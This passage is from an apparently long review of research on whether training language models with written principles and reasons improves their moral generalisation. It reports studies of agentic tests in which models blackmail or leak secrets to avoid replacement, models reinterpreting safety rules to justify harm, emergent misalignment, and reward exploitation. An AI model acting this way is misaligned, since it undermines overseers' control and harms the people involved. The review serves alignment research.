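Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the purpose can even be malicious. They put the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example of insecure code, then removed it after training. The model still learned to write insecure code but was much less likely to misbehave elsewhere than without the line. In a simpler experiment, they trained a model on answers written in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompt said that the model always speaks Spanish, the model later answered in English, often still in capitals.

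The proposed explanation is that if the prompt already makes Spanish or malice likely, the penalty on the response during fine-tuning is small, so training does less to change how the model behaves without the prompt. The prompt's content matters, since one that described the flaws in the code worked, while a very similar one that left them out did not.

The method also helped with a dataset in which the assistant only expressed harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on this made models somewhat misaligned too. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model infers bad intent from the odd answers unless the extra line explains them. If so, a model that isn't given the reason for an example infers one, and that reason can be wrong.

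Kutasov and colleagues used the same effect in reverse. One of their instructions told the assistant to stop at nothing to reach its goals. According to them, training on well-behaved responses reduces misconduct more when this instruction comes before the responses, because it would normally encourage misconduct. This works without adding new reasons to the responses. So part of what looks like the effect of good reasoning in training data could come from how much the good behaviour differs from the behaviour the context would normally produce.

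A parallel paper with the same short title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), applies the method to code that works only on the test provided. The training prompt asks for such code so that the model won't write it unasked. But Tan and colleagues could bring broad misalignment back with other system prompts, including one that only described the kind of code the model writes. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) recommends leaving the extra prompt line off a small set of examples that show only the desired behaviour. This reduces misbehaviour that nobody asked for, but the model will still misbehave on request.

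### How far the lesson carries

If a model judges a new case mainly by similar cases from its training, reasons would help most with cases unlike those. Liu and colleagues tested this with two collections of rules of thumb that crowd workers wrote, one for Reddit situations and one for chatbots' answers. They fine-tuned small models on 10,000 cases from each collection. Some models learned to give the judgement at once, and others learned to first write a rule of thumb or name a moral foundation (a broad category such as fairness or loyalty). The scores for Mistral-7B, one of these models, measure from 0 to 1 how many words its judgement shares with the annotator's.

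| What the model writes before the judgement | Reddit situations | Chatbots' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.230 | 0.071 |
| A rule of thumb | 0.464 | 0.061 |
| A moral foundation | 0.464 | 0.314 |
| Both | 0.463 | 0.306 |

Writing a rule before the judgement doubled the score on one collection and slightly lowered it on the other. Writing a one-word category instead did at least as well on both. Liu and colleagues suspect that the rules made training harder because they are much longer than the judgements. Another possible problem is that several rules can fit one answer. If the annotator objected to the chatbot's answer about marijuana because the drug was illegal, a model that first wrote a sensible rule about medical treatment would probably then make the wrong judgement.

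The researchers also tested which training cases the models relied on. For each test case, they ranked a sample of training cases by how closely the model's internal representation of each one resembled that of the test case, giving more weight to cases the model had learned well. When judging at least 97% of test cases, the model gave higher probability to the judgements from the higher-ranked half of the sample.

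They conclude that fine-tuned models handle a new moral case well only if they were trained on a very similar one. This would be a serious limitation, because cases that raise the same moral issue may look nothing alike. In one of the collections, throwing a child out of his own birthday party and hiding marijuana from one's mother fall under the same moral foundation. Conversely, the case of the neighbour's curtains looks like the crash but raises the same moral issue as the film.

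When the models wrote a category or a rule first, they drew on training cases that were less similar on the surface to the new case. But in most comparisons, those training cases were no more likely to share the new case's moral foundation.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Any sensible learner treats similar cases alike, so the 97% figure doesn't distinguish a shallow learner from a good one. Sharing a foundation as broad as "authority" is also weak evidence that two cases have the same reasons behind them. The advice experiment is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the conclusion, since conversations about power grids don't look much like a plot to blackmail Kyle. That experiment used a far more capable model, which may have had more to connect the lesson to.

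### Reward models that are right for the wrong reasons

Developers can also include reasons in the comparisons they use for reinforcement learning. A generative reward model writes an assessment of two responses before choosing one, whereas an ordinary reward model only gives scores. Researchers can therefore check the generative model's reasons as well as its choice.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using the example of a person who froze during a presentation. One response comforts them, and the other lectures them about the amygdala. The reward model correctly prefers the comforting response, but it does so because that response has bullet points. A model trained on these scores might learn to use bullet points rather than to be kind.

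A reward model's reasons seem to affect how well it trains another model. Lai and colleagues compared two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which chose the right response in 74.7% and 74.1% of cases on HelpSteer3, a dataset of expert comparisons. RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, and Qwen3-14B for 40%. The researchers then used each to train another model. Reward scores rose in both runs, but the performance of the model trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while that of the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. This comparison shows that accurate verdicts weren't enough to prevent the collapse, but it doesn't prove that the bad reasons caused it, because two reward models can differ in many other ways.

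Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, ran a more controlled experiment on what training does to the reasons. The HelpSteer3 experts had explained their choices, and the researchers broke each explanation into separate points. They then measured how many of those points a reward model also made. They trained one copy with a reward for the right choice alone. For the other copy, the reward was

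$$R = R_{\text{reasons}} \times R_{\text{choice}},$$

where $R_{\text{choice}}$ is 1 for the right choice and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{reasons}}$ is higher the more of the experts' points the model makes and the earlier it makes them. A copy that condemned Ann because films are a waste of time would get the choice right and earn nothing.

Before training, the model made 25% of the experts' points. A copy trained on choices alone made 21%, while a copy trained on both choices and reasons made 37%, although the two learned to choose about equally well during training. The copy trained on choices alone increasingly just praised the winner without comparing it with the loser. This fault appeared in 18% of its reasons before training and 62% afterwards, but in almost none of the other copy's. Training on choices alone made the model's stated reasons worse, presumably because careful checking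 earned no extra reward.

The copies trained on reasons also made better choices on two outside tests. The smaller model scored 82.9% on average with training on reasons and 76.8% without it, and the larger one scored 84.6% and 80.3%. Most of the improvement came from subjects such as code and general knowledge. On the safety questions, which are the closest to moral ones, the smaller model scored 93.2% with training on reasons and 91.7% without it, and the larger one scored 93.6% either way. Scores this high left little room to improve, but the experiment offers hardly any evidence that the benefit extends to moral verdicts.

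It also matters whose reasons count as correct. Wang and colleagues used explanations by human experts. Lai and colleagues had only verdicts for two of their three test datasets, so they asked Gemini 3 Pro to write a justification for each known answer. Gemini also judged whether other models' reasons matched these justifications and, unsurprisingly, performed best itself. A reward model trained against such references learns to favour reasons that match Gemini's, which may have little to do with why the annotators gave their verdicts.

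*PALMs* (2026), a method for predicting the preferences of people in different countries, attaches a rationale to each preferred and each rejected answer but leaves the words of the rationales out of the training penalty. The researchers argue that several reasons are equally plausible for any one choice, so a model that learned to predict them would pick up arbitrary explanations. The three annotators who condemned Ann on different grounds are an example. The drawback is that the model practises choosing an answer from a reason but gets no direct training in writing reasons, which it has to do when it meets a new question.

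### Rewarding the argument itself

A few researchers have tried to reward moral reasoning directly. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) tried to train a small model to reason like a utilitarian, who aims at the best outcome, or like a follower of duty or virtue ethics. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to determine what each theory would recommend in a set of dilemmas. During training, the model earned three points for choosing the recommended act and lost one for choosing the other. It could earn up to two more for using words associated with the theory.

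On 50 new dilemmas, the model's score for agreeing with utilitarianism rose from 0.21 to 0.96, and its score for duty rose from 0.21 to 0.66. Its score for virtue ethics never rose above its starting point of 0.59. Each score measures agreement with one theory relative to the other two, not the share of dilemmas on which the model agreed with it. An and Du reported the best result from each run, measured on the same 50 dilemmas. They also didn't train a copy of the model on the verdicts alone. The verdicts may account for all of the gains, since a model can earn the points for vocabulary by mentioning "duty" in passing.

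De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a model without giving it right answers, hoping that if it learned to argue well, it would also judge well. They extracted 156 conflicts between two duties from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to check that no act could satisfy both duties. A small version of Google's Gemma 4 wrote eight arguments about each conflict from the standpoint of an assigned moral theory. The same model then compared its arguments in pairs, and the training reinforced the winners.

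The model was a reasonable judge of arguments. When its preference didn't depend on which argument came first, it agreed with human raters 78.5% of the time. But its moral judgement on new material didn't improve:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, whichever party that is | 45.3% | 44.0% |
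| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model had mostly learned to sound decisive. Rewarding it for good arguments made "must" and "should" much more common in those arguments, while "because" and "though", which people use to give reasons and admit exceptions, became rarer. The researchers trained only one small model, with a single run of each version, and finding the moral of a fable isn't the same as judging an act. But their two variants of the training, one of which replaced the novels with invented dilemmas, also made verdicts steadier without making the model less inclined to side with the narrator.

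Wang and colleagues found a related problem when they rewarded a reward model for its reasons alone. It began to make choices that contradicted its own reasoning, because the reward didn't depend on the choice. In their main experiment, they rewarded a good reason only if it came with the right verdict. The model that argued about the novels had no such check. It might well excuse Ann if she asked about the evening with the curtains, condemn her if her friend asked, and sound equally confident both times.

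## What does training on written principles and their justifications add?

A developer who wants a model to judge cases like Ann's can collect thousands of verdicts, or write a paragraph about promises and train the model on that. The paragraph is much shorter, but someone still has to turn it into training data. Methods for doing this differ in whether they ever show the model the principle or the reasons for it.

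### From a written principle to training data

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model answers a request, criticises its own answer using a short written principle, and then rewrites it. Suppose Ann asks for a message that will make her friend think she was ill. The model first writes the lie, then notes in its critique that the message would deceive the friend, and finally writes an honest apology. The developers fine-tune the model on Ann's request and the second draft. In a later stage, a model compares pairs of responses and picks the one that fits a principle better. The developers use these choices, instead of human ones, to train a reward model.

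The principle determines what goes into the training data, but it needn't appear there. The model learns from revised answers, and then from comparisons that carry no more explanation than a crowd worker's. Constitutional AI therefore mostly turns principles into demonstrations and verdicts. It is very convenient for developers, who can change the values by editing the text. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) used this method with four constitutions: one consequentialist, one based on duty, one based on virtue and one labelled "Subordinate". A large model criticised and revised answers according to each constitution, and the researchers fine-tuned copies of a small model on 1,000 examples each.

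OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, makes the principle part of the model's reasoning. The model is given a prompt and the relevant rules, writes a chain of thought (step-by-step text before the answer) about how the rules apply, and then answers. Another model filters out poor examples. The developers then delete the rules from the prompt and fine-tune the model on both the reasoning and the answer, so it has to learn to recall the rules. They then use reinforcement learning, with a judge that scores answers against the rules. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used a similar method on a small OpenAI model. They kept only examples in which both the reasoning and the answer agreed with their constitution, and they didn't score the reasoning during reinforcement learning.

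This gives the model practice in drawing a verdict from a stated principle, which is close to one of the abilities Hills describes. But the training still presents the principle only through cases to which it has already been applied.

Midtraining instead starts with texts about the spec. A language model writes thousands of them, in the style of blog posts, emails or research papers. Developers train a base model on these texts with the ordinary pretraining objective, and only then fine-tune it on demonstrations. The texts can include long explanations of why a rule exists, even though no user has asked for them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, expected this to help because demonstrations often fit more than one principle. The model could first learn from the texts which principle its developers intended, and then see the demonstrations.

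### What a taste for cream cheese can mean

Li and colleagues illustrated this with chat transcripts in which the assistant says which cheeses it prefers, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone with these preferences might value things that ordinary people can afford, favour American culture, or just like cream cheese. The transcripts fit all three explanations, just as the labels on Ann's film and the crash fitted several rules about promises.

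The researchers wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, one explaining them by affordability and the other by a pro-American outlook. They midtrained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small base model, each on documents about one of the specs, and then fine-tuned both on the same transcripts. The copies diverged on subjects that never came up in the transcripts. The copy trained on the affordability spec preferred more affordable things in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

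This result depended on both stages. The transcripts were identical, so they can't explain the difference. But copies that had only read the documents showed the values less strongly than copies that had also been trained on the cheese transcripts. The demonstrations apparently taught the model to act on an explanation it had already read.

This is the clearest evidence that a justification can change what a model learns even when the verdicts stay the same. It is also a little worrying, because both explanations changed what the model learned, and neither had to be true to do so.

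### From cheese to blackmail

Li and colleagues then turned to agentic misalignment tests like the one with Kyle. In these tests, the model could avoid being replaced by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. The researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation, which explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that a good end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

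The fine-tuning data consisted of short conversations in which the assistant behaves as the spec asks. None of them looked like the test, in which the model has to work through a long series of emails and discover the temptation for itself. The researchers compared the full method with fine-tuning on chains of thought, which they based on the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment. These are the average rates of misconduct:

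| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with chain of thought | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Midtraining alone produced much worse results than these. But midtraining followed by fine-tuning without chain of thought beat fine-tuning alone with chain of thought. This may help developers who want to avoid training on the chain of thought so that they can monitor it for signs of bad intentions.

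The advantage of midtraining shrinks with more fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen3-32B, midtraining cut the number of chain-of-thought examples needed for a given result by a factor of about ten. With enough examples, though, fine-tuning on chains of thought did as well, and both methods brought misconduct too close to zero for the test to distinguish them. These runs used only one random seed, and the tenfold reduction excludes the 41 million tokens of midtraining.

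This result fits the theory of learning from reasons. But the examples included reasoning too, so the comparison is between two ways of supplying reasons. It also doesn't separate the effect of the spec's justifications from the effect of its subject matter, because the models had read at length about AI systems facing replacement, the same situation used in the test.

### Constitutions and stories

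Anthropic's own experiments used documents less like the test. In addition to the conversations in which Claude gives advice, Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on machine-written documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large mixture of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

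The researchers think the models misbehaved partly because the test reads like the opening of a drama, and pretraining had taught them how an AI usually behaves in one. In a version of another test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI had a name other than Claude. Stories about decent AI systems could change how a model expects AI characters to behave. They also show how a character reaches a decision, which gives the model reasons along with the conduct.

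Kutasov and colleagues found that adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. They say they don't know which feature of the stories was responsible, and that any stories in which AI systems are kind and ethical might work as well. They didn't test stories that kept the same events but left out the character's reasons, so the result can't show what the reasons contributed.

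The format of the text mattered too. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better, and made up less about it, than separate models trained on question-and-answer versions of each set. This may be because models acquire most of their knowledge from documents during pretraining. A chat transcript that contains unfamiliar claims might instead teach the model that the assistant makes things up when asked about its values.

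Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which the researchers take as a sign that the models hadn't just memorised it. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more training could have improved both recall and behaviour. After this training, models also gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, much as a person can describe her church's teachings accurately but hold another view. This difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

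Researchers at Google DeepMind tried similar methods on Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a document listing the traits they wanted, generated texts about a world in which Gemini has them, and midtrained the model on those texts. They then fine-tuned it on conversations that displayed the traits. They tested whether the model would confirm a patient's delusions while playing a therapist, and whether it would break constraints to meet a target. They also ran agentic misalignment tests and had an adaptive opponent spend five turns trying to make the model violate a trait. Fine-tuning helped on all four tests. Midtraining helped on most of them and often added to the effect of fine-tuning.

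It took them weeks to get that far. Their early midtrained models could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation, and other attempts badly damaged the model's general abilities. In an early fine-tuning run, they gave the model many examples of asking for clarification, to teach it to do so when a request was unclear. It began asking even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each example was sensible, but nearly all of them showed situations where asking was right.

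A list of principles can cause the same problem. If every document about promises shows someone keeping one, a model may learn that people should always keep promises, and it would then tell Ann to go to the airport even after the airline has cancelled the flight. The traits document that worked best for the DeepMind researchers also explained how to weigh traits against one another and when not to follow them. They didn't test the document without those explanations, and it differed from earlier ones in other ways.

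### Reasons, or just more text?

A spec with justifications is longer than one without, and usually more detailed. Li and colleagues therefore wrote three specs around the same five rules. One stated only the rules. Another explained the values and motives behind each rule. The third gave no explanations but split each rule into enough subrules to match the second in length. The researchers used the same amount of training data for each spec.

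For a rule about keeping promises, the subrules might cover promises to drive someone to the airport, repay a loan or come to dinner. The explanation would be that people make plans around promises. A subrule might help with a new case by covering it directly, and the explanation might help because the model can work out what follows from it.

Both longer specs reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules. Detail can therefore do some of the work that people credit to reasons. The explanations had a clearer advantage on one particular fault, which Li and colleagues call policy misuse. Some models trained on the bare rules reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify doing harm. The rates were as follows:

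| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Length can't explain the gap between 12% and 2%. A plausible explanation is that a reason limits how far a model can stretch a rule. If Ann may break a promise when someone is in "serious danger", a motivated reader could decide that a neighbour without curtains is in serious danger from burglars. Subrules about car crashes and gas leaks don't exclude this. A reader who knows that the exception exists because hardly anyone would want a lift at the cost of a stranger's life will find it harder to count missing curtains as serious danger. On Qwen3-32B, however, the figure with subrules was already only 2%, so reasons had little room to improve on it.

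Khursheed and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They also trained versions of one model on three constitutions that shared five rules. The first constitution gave no reason for the rules, the second said that the model had to follow them because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived four of them from the fifth, loyalty to American interests. The models learned these motivations. When asked why they had made a choice, models trained on the second constitution cited the constitution, and those trained on the third cited the benefit to America. But the motivation made little difference to how the models behaved on tests of misalignment and honesty, even after further training that rewarded breaking the rules.

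The reasons in that experiment are peculiar, though. According to the constitution, the model should avoid causing serious harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. This resembles the reasoning of Kant's shopkeeper, who gives correct change out of self-interest. It explains why somebody might want to follow the rule but not what is wrong with hurting people. A person with only this reason could tell a serious harm from a trivial one only by its effect on America's reputation. The experiment counts against the idea that any justification will do, but it is weaker evidence about moral justifications. The researchers also trained only one model per constitution and used a single small model family.

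### A larger test of explicit reasoning

The University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety* (2026) summarises a larger-scale study of midtraining led by Oxford doctoral student Desiree Cho. Her team extracted 40 values from Anthropic's constitution and had Claude write documents about them. Some documents contained a passage that reasoned explicitly about what to do. The team made a second set by removing those passages, and also varied whether training began with the most central values.

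The researchers midtrained copies of a model with 120 billion parameters on these documents, mixed evenly with ordinary text, while a control copy got ordinary text only. The copies trained on the documents answered new safety questions better and blackmailed less. Their blackmail rate was 18.5 percentage points lower than the control's straight after midtraining, 18.7 points lower after fine-tuning, and 17.5 points lower after another round of training on unrelated mathematics problems. Fine-tuning made every copy more likely to blackmail, including the control.

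The passages of explicit reasoning made little lasting difference, even though the documents that included them were nearly twice as long in total (258 million tokens against 137 million). The order of the values also made little lasting difference. Immediately after midtraining, the copies trained on the reasoning did behave differently when values conflicted, but not always for the better. They more often favoured options that were compliant but ethically worse.

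The comparison doesn't show that justifications are unimportant, because it varied whether a document works through a decision, whereas Li and colleagues varied whether the spec explained its rules. The constitution explains many of its own rules, so a document about it can give reasons even without a passage of deliberation. Cho's team also suspects that it may not have specified the reasoning passages precisely enough to teach anything different.

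They also caution that they used only one constitution, did far less fine-tuning than the largest open projects, and didn't test whether training on the same content during fine-tuning would have worked just as well.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) adds a control that most of this work lacks. The researchers midtrained one model on about 230,000 fictional documents in which AI systems do the right thing, and another on a similar number in which they do the wrong thing. Both sets explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. A third model skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

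The models ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. On more varied chat tests, both midtrained models did at least as well as the model without midtraining, and the two mostly did about equally well. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI systems did better than the one trained on documents about good ones. On average, the models did not differ significantly on tests where they acted as agents.

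The OpenAI researchers suggest that the documents may have helped by making the subject of AI misconduct more prominent, whatever the AI systems in them did. If so, some of the benefit that other studies attribute to principles or reasons may come from the topic. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two cheese specs had opposite effects where they disagreed, and the model that had read about good behaviour did better on the blackmail test. The OpenAI documents were also stories about particular choices and didn't set out a spec, so they are a poor substitute for a constitution. Still, experiments like those of Li and Kutasov would be better with a control that has the wrong content, such as a model trained on a constitution that gives the right rules but reasons that don't support them.

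### When later training points the other way

Straight after midtraining, the constitutional copies in Cho's study also did better when a user pressed them over two turns or when two values conflicted, and they behaved more consistently when told that nobody was watching. These advantages disappeared after fine-tuning, but the blackmail result lasted. This may be because refusing to blackmail can become a default, whereas resisting pressure requires a model to keep applying a value while somebody argues against it. The explanation is tentative, since the blackmail scenario also puts the model under some pressure.

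Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, and that the model continued to improve. But this reinforcement learning was also meant to make the model less harmful. Other later training may conflict with the constitution, and the researchers say their methods wouldn't necessarily stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards.

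In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when later training conflicts with midtraining. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading runs to ships' crews, either by following a charter, which gives each run to a qualified crew that hasn't had many lately, or by choosing the cheapest crew. They midtrained models on documents about one kind of clerk or the other, fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which both motives favour the same crew, and tested them on cases in which the motives conflict.

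With these examples alone, the models followed whichever motive they had read about, much as in the cheese experiment. Then the researchers replaced 164 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive:

| Documents described | Conflicting examples | Followed the motive in the documents |
|---|---|---|
| The charter | none | 90% |
| The charter | 2% | 13% |
| Profit | none | 92% |
| Profit | 2% | 46% |

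The 164 examples could outweigh 190 million tokens of midtraining because they are the only ones that indicate which motive the clerk should have, and they all contradict the documents. In the other 8,028 examples, both motives lead to the same choice. A sensible new employee who had read a handbook about fairness would also conclude that saving money mattered more after seeing her manager choose the cheaper crew 164 times out of 164. Developers have to find such examples among millions of others, and a rushed annotator or a carelessly designed reward could easily introduce them.

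The model that switched to profit was hard to spot in conversation because it described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before. When the researchers trained another model with reinforcement learning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its chain of thought before choosing the cheapest crew. The model seems to have kept the principle as something to talk about, like the hedge fund manager who can explain why raising the price would be wrong.

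Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach rules that no demonstration covers. In this test, the fine-tuning examples showed the model following only five of the charter's seven clauses. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain was smaller when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with descriptions. Part of the effect of documents about a principle may therefore come from the examples they contain.

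However, the charter's articles are procedures without justifications. One settles a tie between crews by their rank in a registry. Nobody could work that rule out from a belief in fairness, so the experiment is a hard test for written rules but barely tests the effect of reasons. A model that understood why promises matter would have a better chance with the cancelled flight. Most of the experiments also used one training run per condition, and AI companies may have better midtraining methods than the public ones.

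People at those companies don't seem to think they have solved the problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) sets out the plans of the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally. Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This general judgement doesn't compare training with reasons to training without them. But it comes from the developer that has put the most effort into explaining its rules to its models, and it was made seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*.

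### The case for firm rules

Li and colleagues trace some of the differences between OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution to a disagreement about rules and judgement. The argument for rules is that a clear and comprehensive set guides a model in more situations, while values may be too vague to constrain it in unfamiliar ones. The argument for judgement is that no set of rules covers every situation, and a model that has learned the reasons for the rules can work out what to do where they don't apply. The difference is one of emphasis, since Askell and colleagues keep some firm rules in the constitution alongside the explanations.

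Firm rules have advantages that don't depend on how models learn. Anyone can check whether a model kept a promise, but checking whether it weighed the promise properly requires a second moral judgement. Rules are also harder to argue away. The model that blackmailed Kyle weighed blackmail against its mission, which it would not have done if it had treated blackmail as forbidden.

A manipulative user can exploit the reasons an assistant has learned. If promises matter because other people plan around them, someone who wants Ann's assistant to cancel a lift she promised a friend need only persuade it that the friend has made other plans. An assistant that followed only the rule would ignore this claim, whether or not it was true.

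A rule can't prevent a model from deciding that the rule doesn't apply. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, bare rules led to the most policy misuse, and explaining the rules reduced it more than adding subrules did. A rule is still binding when it comes with reasons, and the model can use them to recognize which interpretations are cheating. This evidence comes from models whose later training didn't reward cheating. When Khursheed and colleagues rewarded a model for breaking a rule, it learned to argue that the rule didn't cover the case, and it did so about as often when the rule came with a reason as when it didn't. The reasons they gave were odd, but the result suggests that neither a firm rule nor an explained one will last long if training rewards the model for getting around it.

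None of these experiments compared rules with judgement alone, because every spec that Li and colleagues tested contained the same five rules. The experiments support explaining rules, which a developer can do while still making some of them hard to set aside. For example, the principle about promises could keep its justification and add a firm requirement that Ann's assistant ring the friend and ask before it decides that nobody is counting on her any more.

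## Does a model that states good reasons understand them?

A model trained on the paragraph about promises can probably write another like it, explaining that people make plans around promises, applying this to Ann and her film, and adding something sensible about emergencies. Someone who understood promises could write this, but so could a model that had only learned how such paragraphs usually go.

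### The facsimile problem

A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Haas and colleagues (2026) call this the facsimile problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the paper, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that a model shows moral performance if it gives morally appropriate answers and moral competence if it bases those answers on the considerations that matter morally.

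Asking people which answers they prefer won't show whether a model understands the reasons it gives, because a good imitation of understanding would please them too. May mentions studies in which many people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to other people's, and even to that of the Ethicist column in the *New York Times*.

The researchers propose harder tests. The cases should be new, since models have probably trained on the standard moral puzzles and the commentary on them. They should also be difficult for a model that guesses what the questioner wants to hear. One of the paper's examples involves artificial insemination and a very unusual family relationship, a subject on which training data will contain few opinions.

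Testers should also vary the wording and format of a question, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. They should add and remove details of a case too. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, so a competent model should change its verdict when the party is mentioned. It should not change its verdict because the lie was told on a Monday rather than a Tuesday.

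The researchers also point out that norms vary between cultures, a difficulty that no clever question can remove. They suggest that culturally specific tests may be necessary.

These proposals address one kind of imitation. A model that has memorised the usual things to say about promises should fail when a case is strange enough. But someone could still call a model a facsimile because it has no beliefs, even if it handled every new case correctly and for the right reasons, and testing it on more cases could not settle that dispute.

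### A test plan

Hills's six abilities are mostly things a learner can be asked to do, so they convert easily into tests. These use Ann's evening:

| Ability | Test | Sign of imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an explanation | Say that Ann could stay in after the airline cancelled the flight *because it was raining*, and ask whether this explains it | Accepts any explanation that comes with the right verdict |
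| Explain in its own words | Ask it to explain the film to a child who doesn't know the word "promise" | Falls back on stock phrases about trust |
| Draw a verdict from a reason | Say only that someone was counting on Ann and that what she was doing could wait | Gives a verdict that ignores the reason |
| Do the same for a similar case | Replace the curtains with a smell of gas, then with a crossword | Gives both the same verdict |
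| Supply the reason for a verdict | Say that Ann did wrong, and describe the whole evening, rain included | Lists everything |
| Do the same for a similar case | Say that she was right to stay for the gas and wrong to stay for the crossword | Gives a reason that fits both |

Researchers have tested parts of this plan, though usually in ways that also measured other abilities. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* points out that benchmarks use different definitions of moral competence and therefore lead to different conclusions about what models can do.

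### Finding the reason

Before a model can give a reason, it has to work out which facts matter, and most tests do this for it. Snoswell and colleagues judged that only one of the 69 papers in their survey gave models raw information and left them to pick out what mattered. They compare the usual approach to doing 99% of the work and then testing the model on the last 1%. For example, a description of Ann's evening that mentions only a promise, a friend and a film already gives the model most of the answer.

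In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral scenarios and asked them to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what further information would help. Members of the public answered the same questions. Several hundred other people then compared the answers in pairs, without judging whether the verdicts matched an official one.

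On 12 scenarios from published work, every model did at least as well as the public on all five tasks. The researchers then used 12 new scenarios, with morally loaded language removed and irrelevant details left in. On these, three of the six models were worse than the public at identifying what mattered. The researchers estimate that a judge would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list of features to the human one about 41% of the time, compared with 53% for the published scenarios. The models were still about as good as people at saying why a feature mattered and at reaching a conclusion.

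This looks like the philosopher who reasons well about fairness only after a colleague has pointed out the inequality in his own department. However, the new scenarios, unlike the old ones, contained irrelevant details and couldn't have been in the models' training data, so either difference could explain the drop. The judges also changed, from mostly North American to mostly British.

The comparison favoured the humans, because the researchers picked the best of several people's answers for each scenario but used each model's first attempt. Professional philosophers did no better than the public in the second experiment, perhaps because they have no special skill at this or because the judges couldn't recognise it. The models are all out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

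The test also differs from Hills's in that it did not give the models a verdict and ask for the reason behind it. The instructions told the models to look for moral features, whereas a model that manages Ann's diary has to notice without prompting that an entry about an airport is a promise to somebody.

### Following and giving explanations

For *MOREBENCH* (2025), 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote checklists of at least 20 points each for 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas the model advises a person, and in others it has to act. In Ann's case, a model might gain credit for noticing that her friend has no other way to get to the airport, and lose credit for suggesting that she pretend to be ill. The researchers mainly graded thinking traces, the text a model writes before answering (or a summary of it, where a company doesn't release the original).

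The benchmark doesn't reward a particular verdict. When experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas, the two sets scored about the same. Averaged over 14 models, the traces met these shares of the criteria:

| What the criteria cover | Share met |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% |
| Giving clear, well-supported reasoning | 53.6% |
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
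| Offering practical help | 50.1% |
| Explaining how considerations bear on one another | 47.9% |

So the models were much better at avoiding harmful answers than at connecting considerations. In one dilemma about AI chess tutors, GPT-5-mini pointed out that students who rely on the tutor might think less for themselves and then play worse at their next tournament, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

A checklist is a better test of thoroughness than of understanding. In each of the five model families compared by size, a smaller model scored higher than the largest, probably because smaller models write out more of their steps and so mention more of the listed points. Correcting for length reversed this result in four of the families. A model could score well by mentioning everything about Ann's evening that might matter, while Julie, who does the right thing and says only that it would be unkind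 not to help, would score very badly.

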